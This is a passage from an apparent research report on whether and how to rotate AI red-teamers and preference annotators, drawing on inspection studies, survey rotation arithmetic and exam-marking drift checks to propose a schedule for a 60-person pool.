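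*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports how 17 people in China described their jobs in red-teaming or closely related work. More than half had under a year's experience, and the most experienced had four years. One said that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model look for faults along the same lines and become less creative. This is one person's opinion, and it concerns closeness to developers more than length of service. An employee who shares an office with the developers could pick up their assumptions within weeks, while an outside contractor might work for years without doing so.

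Some of the people interviewed faced limits unrelated to staleness. One searched only for terms on a government list of four to five thousand. Another's boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Teams in that position would report fewer failures however long their members had served. Some teams had hardly any long-serving members, such as one made up entirely of part-time interns.

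### How instructions shape what red-teamers find

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people. Exercises generally lasted between thirty minutes and two weeks, which is partly why they provide little evidence about the effects of years of service.

The researchers then tested how much the instructions matter. They took the instructions from five real exercises, including those of Ganguli and Kim, and rewrote them into 45 versions that named different harms in more or less detail. They gave each version to the same AI attacker, which made 22,500 attempts on five models. Attempts succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 percent when they didn't. They succeeded 15.1 percent of the time when the instructions defined the harm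 and 18.7 percent when they didn't. Each of the five original sets either had or lacked each feature, so other differences between the sets may explain part of these gaps.

The area of harm affected the odds of success almost as much as the model under attack did. A typical change of area multiplied the odds by about 1.24, and a typical change of model by about 1.31. Those changes would raise a 17 percent success rate to about 20 and 21 percent, respectively. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the range of risks an exercise covers "is a design decision rather than a discovery".

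No people took part in the simulations, and human red-teamers may follow instructions less closely than an AI attacker does. But if people react similarly, a team that has worked from the same instructions for two years may seem stale when the instructions are the problem. A company can test this by rewriting them, which costs far less than replacing the team.

None of these four studies measured the effect of tenure, so they can't show whether a red-teamer finds more or fewer new failures after two years. They do show that red-teamers differ in skill, that people quickly start to reuse what works, and that instructions can restrict a search.

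### Inspectors who return to the same place

The nearest evidence from outside AI comes from inspectors, who also search for faults and may visit the same place many times. An inspector who found a broken fridge in a restaurant last year may go straight to the fridge this year. The owner, expecting this, has repaired it, and neither of them checks the storeroom, which now has mice. Similarly, a red team could miss failures elsewhere if it keeps testing the same areas after engineers have fixed the failures it reported.

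*A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) studies Florida restaurant inspections from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported 12.7 to 17.5 percent more violations than inspectors making their second visit, and the gap was larger when the previous inspector had visited more often. Jin and Lee attribute part of the gap to fresher eyes and part to differences in strictness and taste between inspectors. A company could get the second benefit, which comes from variety, by having two veteran red-teamers swap models.

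Familiarity made less difference in factory audits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers in 66 countries, comparing each supplier with itself over time. Teams reported 4 percent fewer violations when at least one member had audited the supplier before, or about 6.2 per audit instead of the average 6.5.

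Violations also fell from one audit to the next whether or not an auditor returned. Suppliers had nearly one violation fewer at their second audit than at their first, and 2.8 fewer at their fourth. Having a familiar auditor accounted for only about 0.3 of a violation, so most of the decline had other causes. The factories may have fixed some of their problems.

The same study supports keeping experienced people. Teams with longer-serving auditors reported more violations, though the gain shrank as tenure increased. Only experience of a particular site was associated with fewer findings. An auditor can build experience without getting to know any one site by visiting many factories once each, and a red-teamer could likewise stay in the job for years while moving between models or kinds of harm.

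The team's gender mix and who paid for the audit mattered as well. Teams of men and women reported 7 percent more violations than all-male teams. Audits paid for by the supplier or its agents found 8 percent fewer violations than audits paid for by the buyer, which is twice the difference associated with familiarity. Financial auditing has both problems, because companies pay their own auditors and often keep them for years. US law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to rotate off after five years, which addresses familiarity, but the company still pays. AI developers usually pay their red-teamers too, so bringing in new red-teamers would not make the team independent.

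A newcomer may report more violations than a veteran because they notice more, or because they write down trivial faults that a veteran would sensibly ignore. Counts alone can't show which. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) used a better test, comparing US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device plants with later product recalls. Ball told Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017) that inspectors' findings were "highly predictive" of recalls on their first visit to a plant, but much less so when they returned. According to Medical Xpress' *A fresh set of eyes* (2017), the risk of a recall was 21 percent higher at the same inspector's second visit and 57 percent higher by the third.

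The study covered 4,767 inspections over seven years. *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports an estimate that rotating inspectors would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20 percent. This is a projection from those inspections, not the result of a trial. The evidence also comes mostly from second visits. The appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 1,285 second visits, 171 third visits and only 114 later ones, so it provides little evidence about what happens after ten visits.

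Research on drug plants provides some contrary evidence. In 2005, the trade magazine Pharma Manufacturing reported early findings by a researcher named Macher that FDA investigators were 7 percent more likely to detect problems after taking the agency's basic drug course. Investigators who had inspected few drug plants in the past year found fewer problems when they returned to that work. Macher suggested that investigators might do better if they inspected drug plants full time. These findings are compatible with the study of device plants, because an investigator can specialise in one kind of plant without returning to the same plant.

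Rotation also requires enough people. The FDA did 36 percent fewer drug plant inspections in fiscal year 2023 than in 2019, partly because it had less investigator capacity, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the US government's auditors, the GAO. Researchers quoted by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, want the FDA to hire more inspectors so that it can rotate them. If rotation drives away skilled red-teamers, the lost coverage could easily outweigh a gain from fresh eyes as large as the one seen in factories.

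### How red-teamers differ from inspectors

An inspector who returns to a factory may befriend its managers and give them the benefit of the doubt, or take bribes. A red-teamer can't befriend a model in this way, which removes one reason to expect red-teamers to find fewer problems over time. But they can befriend the developers, and the people Ren and colleagues interviewed were under pressure from coworkers and bosses.

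A factory is usually much the same on an inspector's third visit, but a company may replace its model several times while a red-teamer works there. Each replacement makes some of the red-teamer's knowledge and blind spots irrelevant. How much of each still matters depends on how similar the new model's weaknesses are to the old one's, and we can't learn that from studies of inspectors.

Red-teamers could also go stale sooner because engineers often train the next model on the attacks that the red team found, as Anthropic did in 2022. The new model may then be strongest against the people who tested the old one, and seem safer to them than it would to anyone else.

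Training can protect a model against more than the attacks used in it. In *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers used AI-written attacks to train a small model to follow its higher-priority instructions, and the model also became better at resisting attacks written by people. So a company can't tell from the training method alone whether its veteran red-teamers have an outdated view of the model.

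### Testing a falling discovery rate with a fresh team

Suppose a red team finds 20 failures in a company's March model and only 10 in its June model. The drop could mean that the June model is safer or that the team has got worse at finding failures.

If a model has V weaknesses and the team has a probability s of finding each one, the expected number of finds is

D = V × s

Suppose the March model had 40 weaknesses and the team found half of them. If the team found only 10 in June, engineers might have removed 20 weaknesses while the team's skill stayed the same (20 × 0.5), or all 40 might still have been there and the team found only a quarter of them (40 × 0.25). The team's own results can't distinguish these explanations.

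A fresh team can show whether the June model is safer or the veterans have gone stale. Newcomers as skilled as the veterans were in March should find about 10 weaknesses if the model is safer, but about 20 if it hasn't improved. However, newcomers may be less skilled. A team that finds only a quarter of the weaknesses would find 10 in an unimproved model, and the company would wrongly take this as confirmation that the model is safer.

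The company can avoid this mistake by keeping the March model and randomly assigning half the newcomers to each version. The table shows the expected number of finds.

| Team | March model | June model if it is safer | June model if the veterans are stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Newcomers who find half the weaknesses | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Newcomers who find a quarter | 10 | 5 | 10 |

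Whatever their skill, the newcomers find half as many failures in the June model as in the other model if the June model is safer, and the same number in both if it isn't. Everyone needs the same instructions, time and pay, since a difference in any of these could change the result.

Guo and colleagues instead kept the team the same and changed the model. A pool of 127 red-teamers attacked versions of OpenAI's small model from before and after the new training. Their success rate fell from 36.2 to 11.7 percent of tasks. Less effort can't explain the fall, because they made more attempts per task, about 52 instead of 33. Each person also worked on a different type of task each time, which limited the chance to reuse an old solution. This is good evidence that the model had become harder for that pool to attack, and a fresh team would show whether other people had the same difficulty.

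Both kinds of test need a consistent definition of failure. In Anthropic's 2022 project, the original red-teamer and three reviewers rated how successful attacks were, and their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. So a change of reviewers between March and June could look like a change in the model. The company should have the same reviewers judge all the conversations without knowing which team or model produced them. The reviewers should also rate severity, because a fresh team that finds only three failures may have found the worst one.

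The company can learn more by checking which failures both teams found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a later catch. If two teams find n₁ and n₂ failures in the same model, and m of them are the same, the estimated total is

V ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

If the veterans find 10 failures in the June model and the newcomers find 20, with 5 in common, the estimated total is 40. The teams have found 25 different failures between them, so about 15 remain. If the newcomers find only 10, still with 5 in common, the estimated total is 20. The teams have then found 15, so only about 5 remain.

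The formula works if one team is no more likely to find a failure that the other has found. In practice, some failures are easy for everyone to find, so the teams' lists will overlap more than the formula allows for and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also leaves out failures that neither team could have found. If the instructions lead both teams to ignore code, as the 2022 crowd did, their lists could match perfectly while the model's code still had serious weaknesses.

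## How to rotate an evaluator pool

A company with 60 annotators has to decide how many to replace at a time, how often, and whether those replaced can come back. Nobody seems to have compared these options in AI evaluator pools, so the company has to rely on arithmetic from survey statistics, exam boards' checking methods, and its own judgment.

### Four policies

The simplest policy is no rotation, in which the company keeps everyone who wants to stay and hires only to fill gaps. Under full replacement, everyone leaves on the same date and a new pool takes over. Under staggered terms, all evaluators serve terms of the same length, but only one cohort leaves at a time. A company can also give evaluators a break and let them return for another term, as the US labour survey does with its households.

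Government statisticians have used staggered designs for decades. Cantwell, in *Rotation Designs and Composite Estimation in Sample Surveys*, calls them a compromise between keeping the same sample and drawing a new one each time. Canada's labour survey drops each household after six monthly interviews, and Australia's after eight. The arithmetic of these designs applies to annotators as well as households. One reason for dropping households is to spare them the burden of answering indefinitely, which matters less for annotators when annotation is their paid job.

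The table compares the policies in an invented example. Terms and breaks each last six months, and nobody quits early. Annotators start without bias, and each month of service inflates their approval rate by another percentage point.

| Policy | Same people next month | Same people a year later | Bias of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation | 100% | 100% | Rises by 1 point every month |
| Full replacement | 100%, but 0% at the changeover | 0% | Rises from 0 to 5 points, then drops to 0 |
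| Staggered terms | 83% | 0% | 2.5 points every month |
| Rest and return | 83% | 50% | 2.5 to 5.5 points every month |

Under rest and return, the bias is 2.5 points if the break removes the effect of the first term, and 5.5 points if evaluators resume where they left off. Survey researchers found weaker conditioning when interviews were further apart, which is limited evidence that breaks help evaluators too. But raters of Finnish speaking tests who skipped sessions were more likely to be inconsistent, so returning evaluators probably need retraining.

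### How much overlap to keep

Suppose the company wants to measure how much the pool's approval rate changed between two months. It has n annotators each month, and their individual monthly averages have variance σ². The overlap, p, is the share of the pool that works in both months, and ρ is the correlation between a person's averages in the two months.

If the two pools have nobody in common, the difference between their averages has a variance of σ²/n + σ²/n, or 2σ²/n. Annotators who work in both months bring much the same personal taste to each, and it partly cancels out when the company subtracts one average from the other. The pool has pn such people, so the covariance between the two averages is pρσ²/n. Subtracting it twice gives

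Var(change) = 2σ²(1 − pρ) / n

If the company wants the average over both months instead, shared tastes add up, and the variance is

Var(average) = σ²(1 + pρ) / (2n)

With an overlap of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.6, pρ is 0.45. The overlap multiplies the standard error of the change by √0.55, or 0.74, a fall of 26 percent, and raises the standard error of the average by 20 percent. For 60 annotators whose averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the change falls from 1.8 to 1.4 points, and the standard error of the average rises from 0.9 to 1.1.

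Cantwell's examples use a correlation of 0.8, which is realistic for employment. At that correlation, the variance of a change falls from 1.00 with no overlap to 0.60 when half the sample overlaps and 0.20 when all of it does. A correlation of 0.5 is more realistic for unemployment, so overlap reduces the variance less.

Overlap between successive groups of evaluators helps when a company compares two versions of its model. It is a disadvantage when the company combines labels from several months to train one reward model, because new evaluators would add new tastes. A company that does both could keep a stable group for comparisons and collect training data from a wider group that changes faster.

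The company can estimate ρ from its own records. ρ is different from how often people repeat a single choice. The ChatGPT users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* preferred the same answer only 68 percent of the time after three days. But a person's random reversals largely cancel out over hundreds of pairs, so their monthly average can still be steady.

Neither formula accounts for bias. If everyone who works in both months becomes more lenient, more overlap makes the company's estimate of the change more precise but doesn't remove the error caused by that leniency.

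### Keeping the tenure mix constant

Staggered terms deal with part of that problem. In the example, the pool has six equal cohorts with biases of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, which average 2.5. A month later, the most biased cohort has left, an unbiased one has joined, and the bias of each of the other five has grown by a point. The average is still 2.5, so tenure doesn't distort comparisons between months.

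Under full replacement, the bias rises to 5 percentage points by the sixth month and falls to 0 in the seventh. If the bias is a growing preference for the longer of two equally good answers, the pool chooses the longer one 55 percent of the time just before the changeover and 50 percent just after. The longer answer's bonus in the Bradley-Terry formula therefore falls from 0.20 to 0.

Staggering keeps the bias steady but doesn't remove it. The bias averages 2.5 points over six months under both policies, and under staggered terms every reward model learns a bias of that size. Charts of the pool's average would show nothing wrong. The company would have to shorten the terms to reduce the bias. Three-month terms would cut it to 1 point but require twice as many recruits.

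The mix stays constant only if recruitment does. If the company skips one intake and the oldest cohort leaves on schedule, the remaining five cohorts have an average bias of 3 points. If it hires 20 newcomers instead of 10, the average is 2.1. A hiring freeze can therefore make a pool look more lenient, and rapid growth can make it look stricter.

Weighting the labels can repair some of this. With 20 newcomers, the company can count each of their labels as half a label. If half of an older cohort quits, it can count the remaining members' labels twice. This restores the tenure mix, but it doesn't restore the judgments of people who left because they judged differently.

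The increase of 1 point a month is only an assumption. The survey evidence suggests that conditioning is usually small, and it may also stop growing. If it stopped at 3 points, both pools would become steady, at 3 points without rotation and 2 with staggering. Staggering is most useful to a company that doesn't know how its annotators change with service, as is usually the case.

### Judging old answers again

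A company can check whether the pool's standard has moved by mixing anchor items into ordinary work. The idea is well established in exam marking, and the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American school pupils, calls it trend scoring. According to NAEP, current scorers re-score some responses from an earlier assessment, and staff compare the new scores with the old ones. Second scorers also mark 5 percent of the current responses in large state samples and 25 percent in smaller national ones, which shows how often scorers disagree within the same year.

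The programme judges drift against that ordinary disagreement. For questions worth two or three points, NCES, the agency in charge, wants agreement across years to be within 8 percent of the earlier agreement between scorers. It also expects kappa, which allows for chance agreement, to be above 0.7. For questions worth four to six points, the thresholds are 10 percent and 0.6. NCES's *t statistics* describes a further check, in which supervisors compare scores for the same responses and flag questions marked inconsistently.

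A company can borrow the method but not the exam thresholds, which OpenAI's InstructGPT annotators would have missed even without any drift. They agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, which is a kappa of only about 0.45 if each answer in a pair is equally likely to be chosen.

The choice of old items can also create false drift. Suppose a pool judged 1,000 answers in March, and 800 were truly acceptable. Annotators judge each answer correctly 90 percent of the time, so they approved 740. In June, the company picks 100 answers that the pool approved and 100 that it rejected, and has annotators with the same standard and accuracy judge them again. The March pool approved half of these 200 answers, but the June annotators approve 61 percent.

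The June annotators seem 11 points more lenient only because many of the March rejections were mistakes, which they correctly approve, while there were fewer mistaken approvals to reverse. The company can fix the estimate by weighting the March approvals and rejections by their original shares, 74 and 26 percent. The June annotators approve 87.8 percent of the earlier approvals and 34.6 percent of the earlier rejections, and 0.74 × 87.8 + 0.26 × 34.6 gives 74 percent, the same as in March.

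*Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022), a report from the American testing organisation ETS, shows that this mistake can distort both agreement rates and t-statistics. Weighting corrects the expected values, but the usual significance tests may still be wrong. The report adds that the problem also arises when a machine does one of the two rounds of scoring, so it affects companies that check an AI judge against people. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) found that tests that account for how the old papers were chosen had good power to detect drift. A company can avoid the complication by choosing its anchors at random.

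Anchors can reveal a change in the pool's average, whoever is in the pool. Hidden repeats, which are pairs the same person has already judged, can show whether individuals have changed. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) used hidden repeats. Two researchers labelled 1,000 uses of "rather than", a phrase many readers associate with AI writing, as annoying or legitimate. In each batch, 40 items from early in the work came back later under new identifiers, and the study left these repeats out of its rates.

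One of the two labellers reported that labelling so many examples had made them notice some uses more readily. This is a little direct evidence for sensitisation, but it is one person's impression, and both labellers were authors who expected recent uses to annoy them more. Zamaraeva and colleagues responded by recalculating their results within each batch.

Ghafouri and colleagues define an annotator's temporal consistency as the share of repeated items that the annotator judges the same way. When there are two possible answers, a share near one half suggests the annotator had no real preference. But the share is imprecise when it's based on few repeats. If an annotator's true consistency is 68 percent, a test with 40 repeats can easily give a score anywhere from 53 to 83 percent, so a company shouldn't dismiss people over one low score.

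The direction of the reversals is more informative. If the pool reverses its judgment on 100 pairs and switches to the longer answer in 50 of them, the reversals are probably noise, but if it switches to the longer answer in 70, its preferences have probably changed.

A company needs to check more than once a year. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) reviews earlier studies in which raters' severity changed over a month or even from day to day. Park's own simulations suggest that companies should also watch how well raters can tell good work from bad. When a statistical model combined the raters' scores to classify essays, changes in this ability reduced the model's accuracy more than changes in severity, which hardly affected it. Some anchors should therefore contain a clear error that a good annotator ought to catch.

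### Correcting for differences between annotators

Statisticians can also use overlap to improve an estimate after collecting the data, a method called composite estimation. It combines the current average with a second estimate, which is last month's average plus the change among people who worked in both months:

C = (1 − k) × Y(now) + k × [Y(last month) + Δ]

Here Y is the pool's average, Δ is the change among the people who stayed, and k is the weight on the second estimate. Suppose the pool approved 60 percent of its anchors in March and 57 percent in April, but the approval rate among people who worked in both months fell by only 1 point. The second estimate is then 60 minus 1, or 59 percent. With a k of 0.2, the composite is 57.4 percent, slightly above April's average, because part of the apparent fall probably came from people joining and leaving the pool.

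In Cantwell's example, with half the sample in common and a correlation of 0.8, a composite reduces the variance of the estimated monthly change by about 32 percent and that of the estimated current level by more than 17 percent. The Census Bureau has used a version called the AK composite for decades (Bonnéry, Cheng and Lahiri, 2020, *An evaluation of design-based properties of different composite estimators*).

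For annotators, however, the method can undo the benefit of a constant tenure mix. In the staggered example, the pool's average bias is always 2.5 points, but everyone who stays becomes 1 point more lenient each month. The composite adds that point of conditioning as if it were real change. If the company carries each month's composite into the next with a k of 0.5, the bias grows until it settles at 3.5 points. The 2018 version of Bonnéry's paper, *An Evaluation of Design-based Properties of Different Composite Estimators*, found that the AK composite was very sensitive to rotation-group bias but the regression composite was not. A company would be wise to use plain averages until it has a good estimate of how its annotators change with tenure.

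Companies that collect scores for single answers can adjust for each annotator's use of the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models the score that annotator j gives an answer as

score = αⱼ × r + βⱼ

where r is the reward model's score for the answer, βⱼ is the annotator's baseline, and αⱼ is how strongly that person's scores respond to r. A newcomer's first few scores give a poor estimate of these numbers, so the method pulls each estimate towards the pool's average. The weight on the person's own estimate is

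ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance between annotators and V is the uncertainty of the estimate. Suppose annotators' baselines have a standard deviation of 10 points, single scores have a random error of 25, and a newcomer seems to score 12 points above average. After five scores, V is 125 and ω is 0.44, so the company should correct the newcomer's scores by about 5 points. After 50 scores, it should correct them by nearly 11.

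Raj tested the method on 1,394 people from PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings from 2023. It predicted their scores with 8.58 percent less error than a single adjustment for everyone, and with 7.55 percent less when Raj fitted it on earlier ratings and tested it on later ones. It worked worse than the single adjustment when people had given about three ratings, so Raj advises using it only after someone has given five. It also made predictions worse for 28.1 percent of people, so Raj recommends checking its effect on annotators with unusual but genuine views.

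The method doesn't help a company that only needs to know which answer wins. In Raj's test, accuracy on pairs was the same with and without the correction. The method also can't detect a change that the whole pool shares, because the average it uses as its standard changes too. The company would have to estimate the baselines again in each round, using anchors.

Other methods track a person's accuracy while they work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that decides for each item whether to trust a model or ask a human expert. It learns how the expert's accuracy usually changes over a session and also uses a record of the expert's recent correct and wrong answers. In tests based on three real image annotators, it was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a system that ignored time. Most of the gain came from learning the usual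 pattern, since withholding the record lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points.

The experts were mostly simulated, and their accuracy changed within a single session. Because the images had known correct answers, the method suits fact-checking much better than judgments of taste. But Mou and colleagues also found nine real annotators who passed their attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session. A company that relies on attention checks alone could miss such a decline, and shortening sessions might help more than shortening evaluators' terms.

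### A schedule for 60 annotators

The following schedule is for annotators who compare answers all year and whose choices stand in for users' preferences. Specialists who check facts can stay in the pool as long as they remain accurate.

| Part | Setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cohorts | Six of ten people, with one replaced every two months | Survey arithmetic for the even spacing; judgment for the size |
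| Term | Twelve months | Judgment, with some borrowed evidence |
| Break | Six months, then an optional second term | Judgment |
| New cohort | Seven new people and three returning | Judgment |
| Handover | Two weeks, in which old and new cohorts judge some of the same pairs | Judgment, based on how hard recruitment effects are to separate |
| Hidden checks | Two anchors and one repeat in every 60 pairs | Exam-board practice; judgment for the number |

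The case for twelve months is that it is long enough to justify the training and short enough that the company regularly sees how newcomers judge. Mechanical Turk workers stayed about equally accurate for three to nine months, and survey panels show little harm over longer periods, but neither group spent a year reading one model's answers. There is no evidence that twelve months is better than nine or eighteen. Survey panels often turn over much more slowly. *Health in Germany* (Lemcke, Loss and colleagues, 2024) describes a health panel whose organizers plan to add a new cohort every two years and expect a quarter of the members to have left by then.

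Fifty of the 60 annotators would work in any two consecutive two-month rounds, an overlap of 83 percent. Only nine would also have worked a year earlier, so the company would depend on its anchors for comparisons over longer periods.

At 60 pairs a day, each annotator would judge about 80 anchors in a round of 40 working days. With a set of 500, the company could avoid showing anyone the same anchor twice in a year, except as a deliberate repeat. Suppose individual tastes have a standard deviation of 10 points and stay the same between rounds. Chance in 80 judgments then raises the standard deviation of people's averages to about 11.5 points and limits ρ to 0.76. The formula for a change gives a standard error of about 1.3 points, compared with 2.1 if the two rounds shared no annotators.

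A change of more than 2.5 points between rounds would therefore be a reasonable warning sign, and the company would have about an 80 percent chance of noticing a real change of 3.5 points. One overall rate can hide changes in particular tastes, as OpenAI's fixed comparison between human and model summaries could have done, so the company might divide the 500 anchors into five groups that each test one feature, such as length or flattery. With these smaller groups, it could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more in each feature.

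The new cohort should judge the shared pairs before it learns how the old cohort judged them. The company should also avoid changing its guidelines, vendor or AI judge during the handover.

The company needs a fair way to choose which annotators return. If it invites back the people who agree most with their colleagues, it will gradually build a pool with one shared taste. Drawing lots among everyone who still catches clear errors would preserve more variety.

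### Costs and workers' interests

The schedule requires 42 new annotators and 18 returning ones each year. Suppose training takes two weeks for a newcomer and half a week for a returning annotator, and half of the newcomers pass, as in the paraphrase project *What's Mine becomes Yours*. The company would train 84 newcomers to get 42, and all training would take 177 working weeks a year, or 5.7 percent of the pool's working time. Without returning annotators, training would take 7.7 percent. If the company replaced the whole pool every two months, training would take 46 percent.

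These figures leave out lost skill, which is harder to price. When someone leaves, the company loses their memory of hard cases, and it may lose an unusually accurate annotator who is hard to replace. It can save some of this knowledge by paying departing annotators to write up hard cases and train newcomers, though they may also pass on their tastes. Lemcke and colleagues likewise see keeping panel members as the way to recover the cost of recruiting them. They know of no precise evidence on how many surveys a year each member should receive, so choosing the workload takes judgment even in a field with decades of experience.

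Staggered terms also mean that ten people lose this job every two months, mostly to improve the company's measurements. The company should state the end date before people accept the job and, where it can, offer other paid work during the break. If everyone took that work, the company would need about 30 such jobs at any time. A company that can't provide them shouldn't call the break a rest, because most annotators would be unemployed. If many good people would refuse fixed terms, the company may do better to let annotators stay and use anchors to watch for drift.

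Annotators should know that their work contains hidden checks, but not which items these are. Mou and colleagues warn that records of people's accuracy over time could be used to monitor individual workers, and they want such records used only to decide who should judge an item. A company could adopt a similar rule and use the results from repeated items only to assess the pool as a whole. Annotators who fear for their jobs have a reason to memorise their earlier choices, which would make the repeats useless.

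### Different advice for red-teamers

A company shouldn't put its red-teamers on the same schedule, because it needs them to find new failures, and a constant average does little to help with that. It can keep good red-teamers for as long as they want to stay, while changing what they attack. The evidence borrowed from inspectors supports this. Inspectors tended to report less when they returned to the same site, but those with more experience in the job tended to find more.

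Each red-teamer might move to a different model or kind of harm every three or four months. For every major release, the company could also reserve about a fifth of the testing time for people who have never attacked that family of models. These numbers are guesses. Newcomers should start without the veterans' notes, which could steer them towards the same ideas, and read them halfway through to benefit from the veterans' skill.

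The company can have each new group of evaluators attack last year's model alongside the current one, so that last year's model provides a fixed point of comparison between groups. It should also rewrite the instructions regularly.

### Signs that should change the schedule

When the anchor rate moves by more than 2.5 points, the company should find out whose judgments changed. If veterans have changed and new cohorts judge as earlier new cohorts did, long service is the likely cause, and shorter terms may help. If new cohorts start from a different standard while veterans stay the same, recruitment is the likely cause, and the company should slow replacement until it understands the difference. If both groups have changed in the same way, the guidelines or public taste may have changed, and rotation won't help.

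A change in the anchor rate doesn't show whether the pool's judgment has become better or worse, so the company should also test how well each group predicts real users' choices. If newcomers predict those choices better than annotators in their tenth month, the company has a good reason to shorten terms. If the veterans predict them better, it should lengthen terms, even if the two groups disagree about the anchors.

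Recruitment problems are another reason for longer terms. If most recruits fail the training, or each cohort is weaker than the last, regular replacement will lower the quality of the pool even if it reduces drift. When three or four people in a cohort of ten leave within a few months, the company should ask them why, invite them to judge the anchors once more, and adjust the next intake to restore the tenure mix.

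Some signs have more to do with working conditions than with tenure. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, annotators began to give the same label more times in a row, which can mean they have stopped thinking about each item. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, mostly because of two of the three annotators. But a change in the material could have the same effect. Three equally common labels in random order produce an average run of 1.5, and if one label becomes three times as common as each of the others, the average rises to about 1.8. The company should first compare people who received the same mix of items. If the runs are still long, it should try shorter sessions before replacing anyone.

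Retraining is another option, and the company should test whether it works. Hoskens and Wilson tried to compare essay raters who received feedback through their team leaders with raters who did not. The comparison failed, they believed, because the leaders had contaminated it. The company could avoid this by giving the new training to three randomly chosen cohorts with their own team leaders, withholding it from the other three for one round, and comparing how their anchor rates change.
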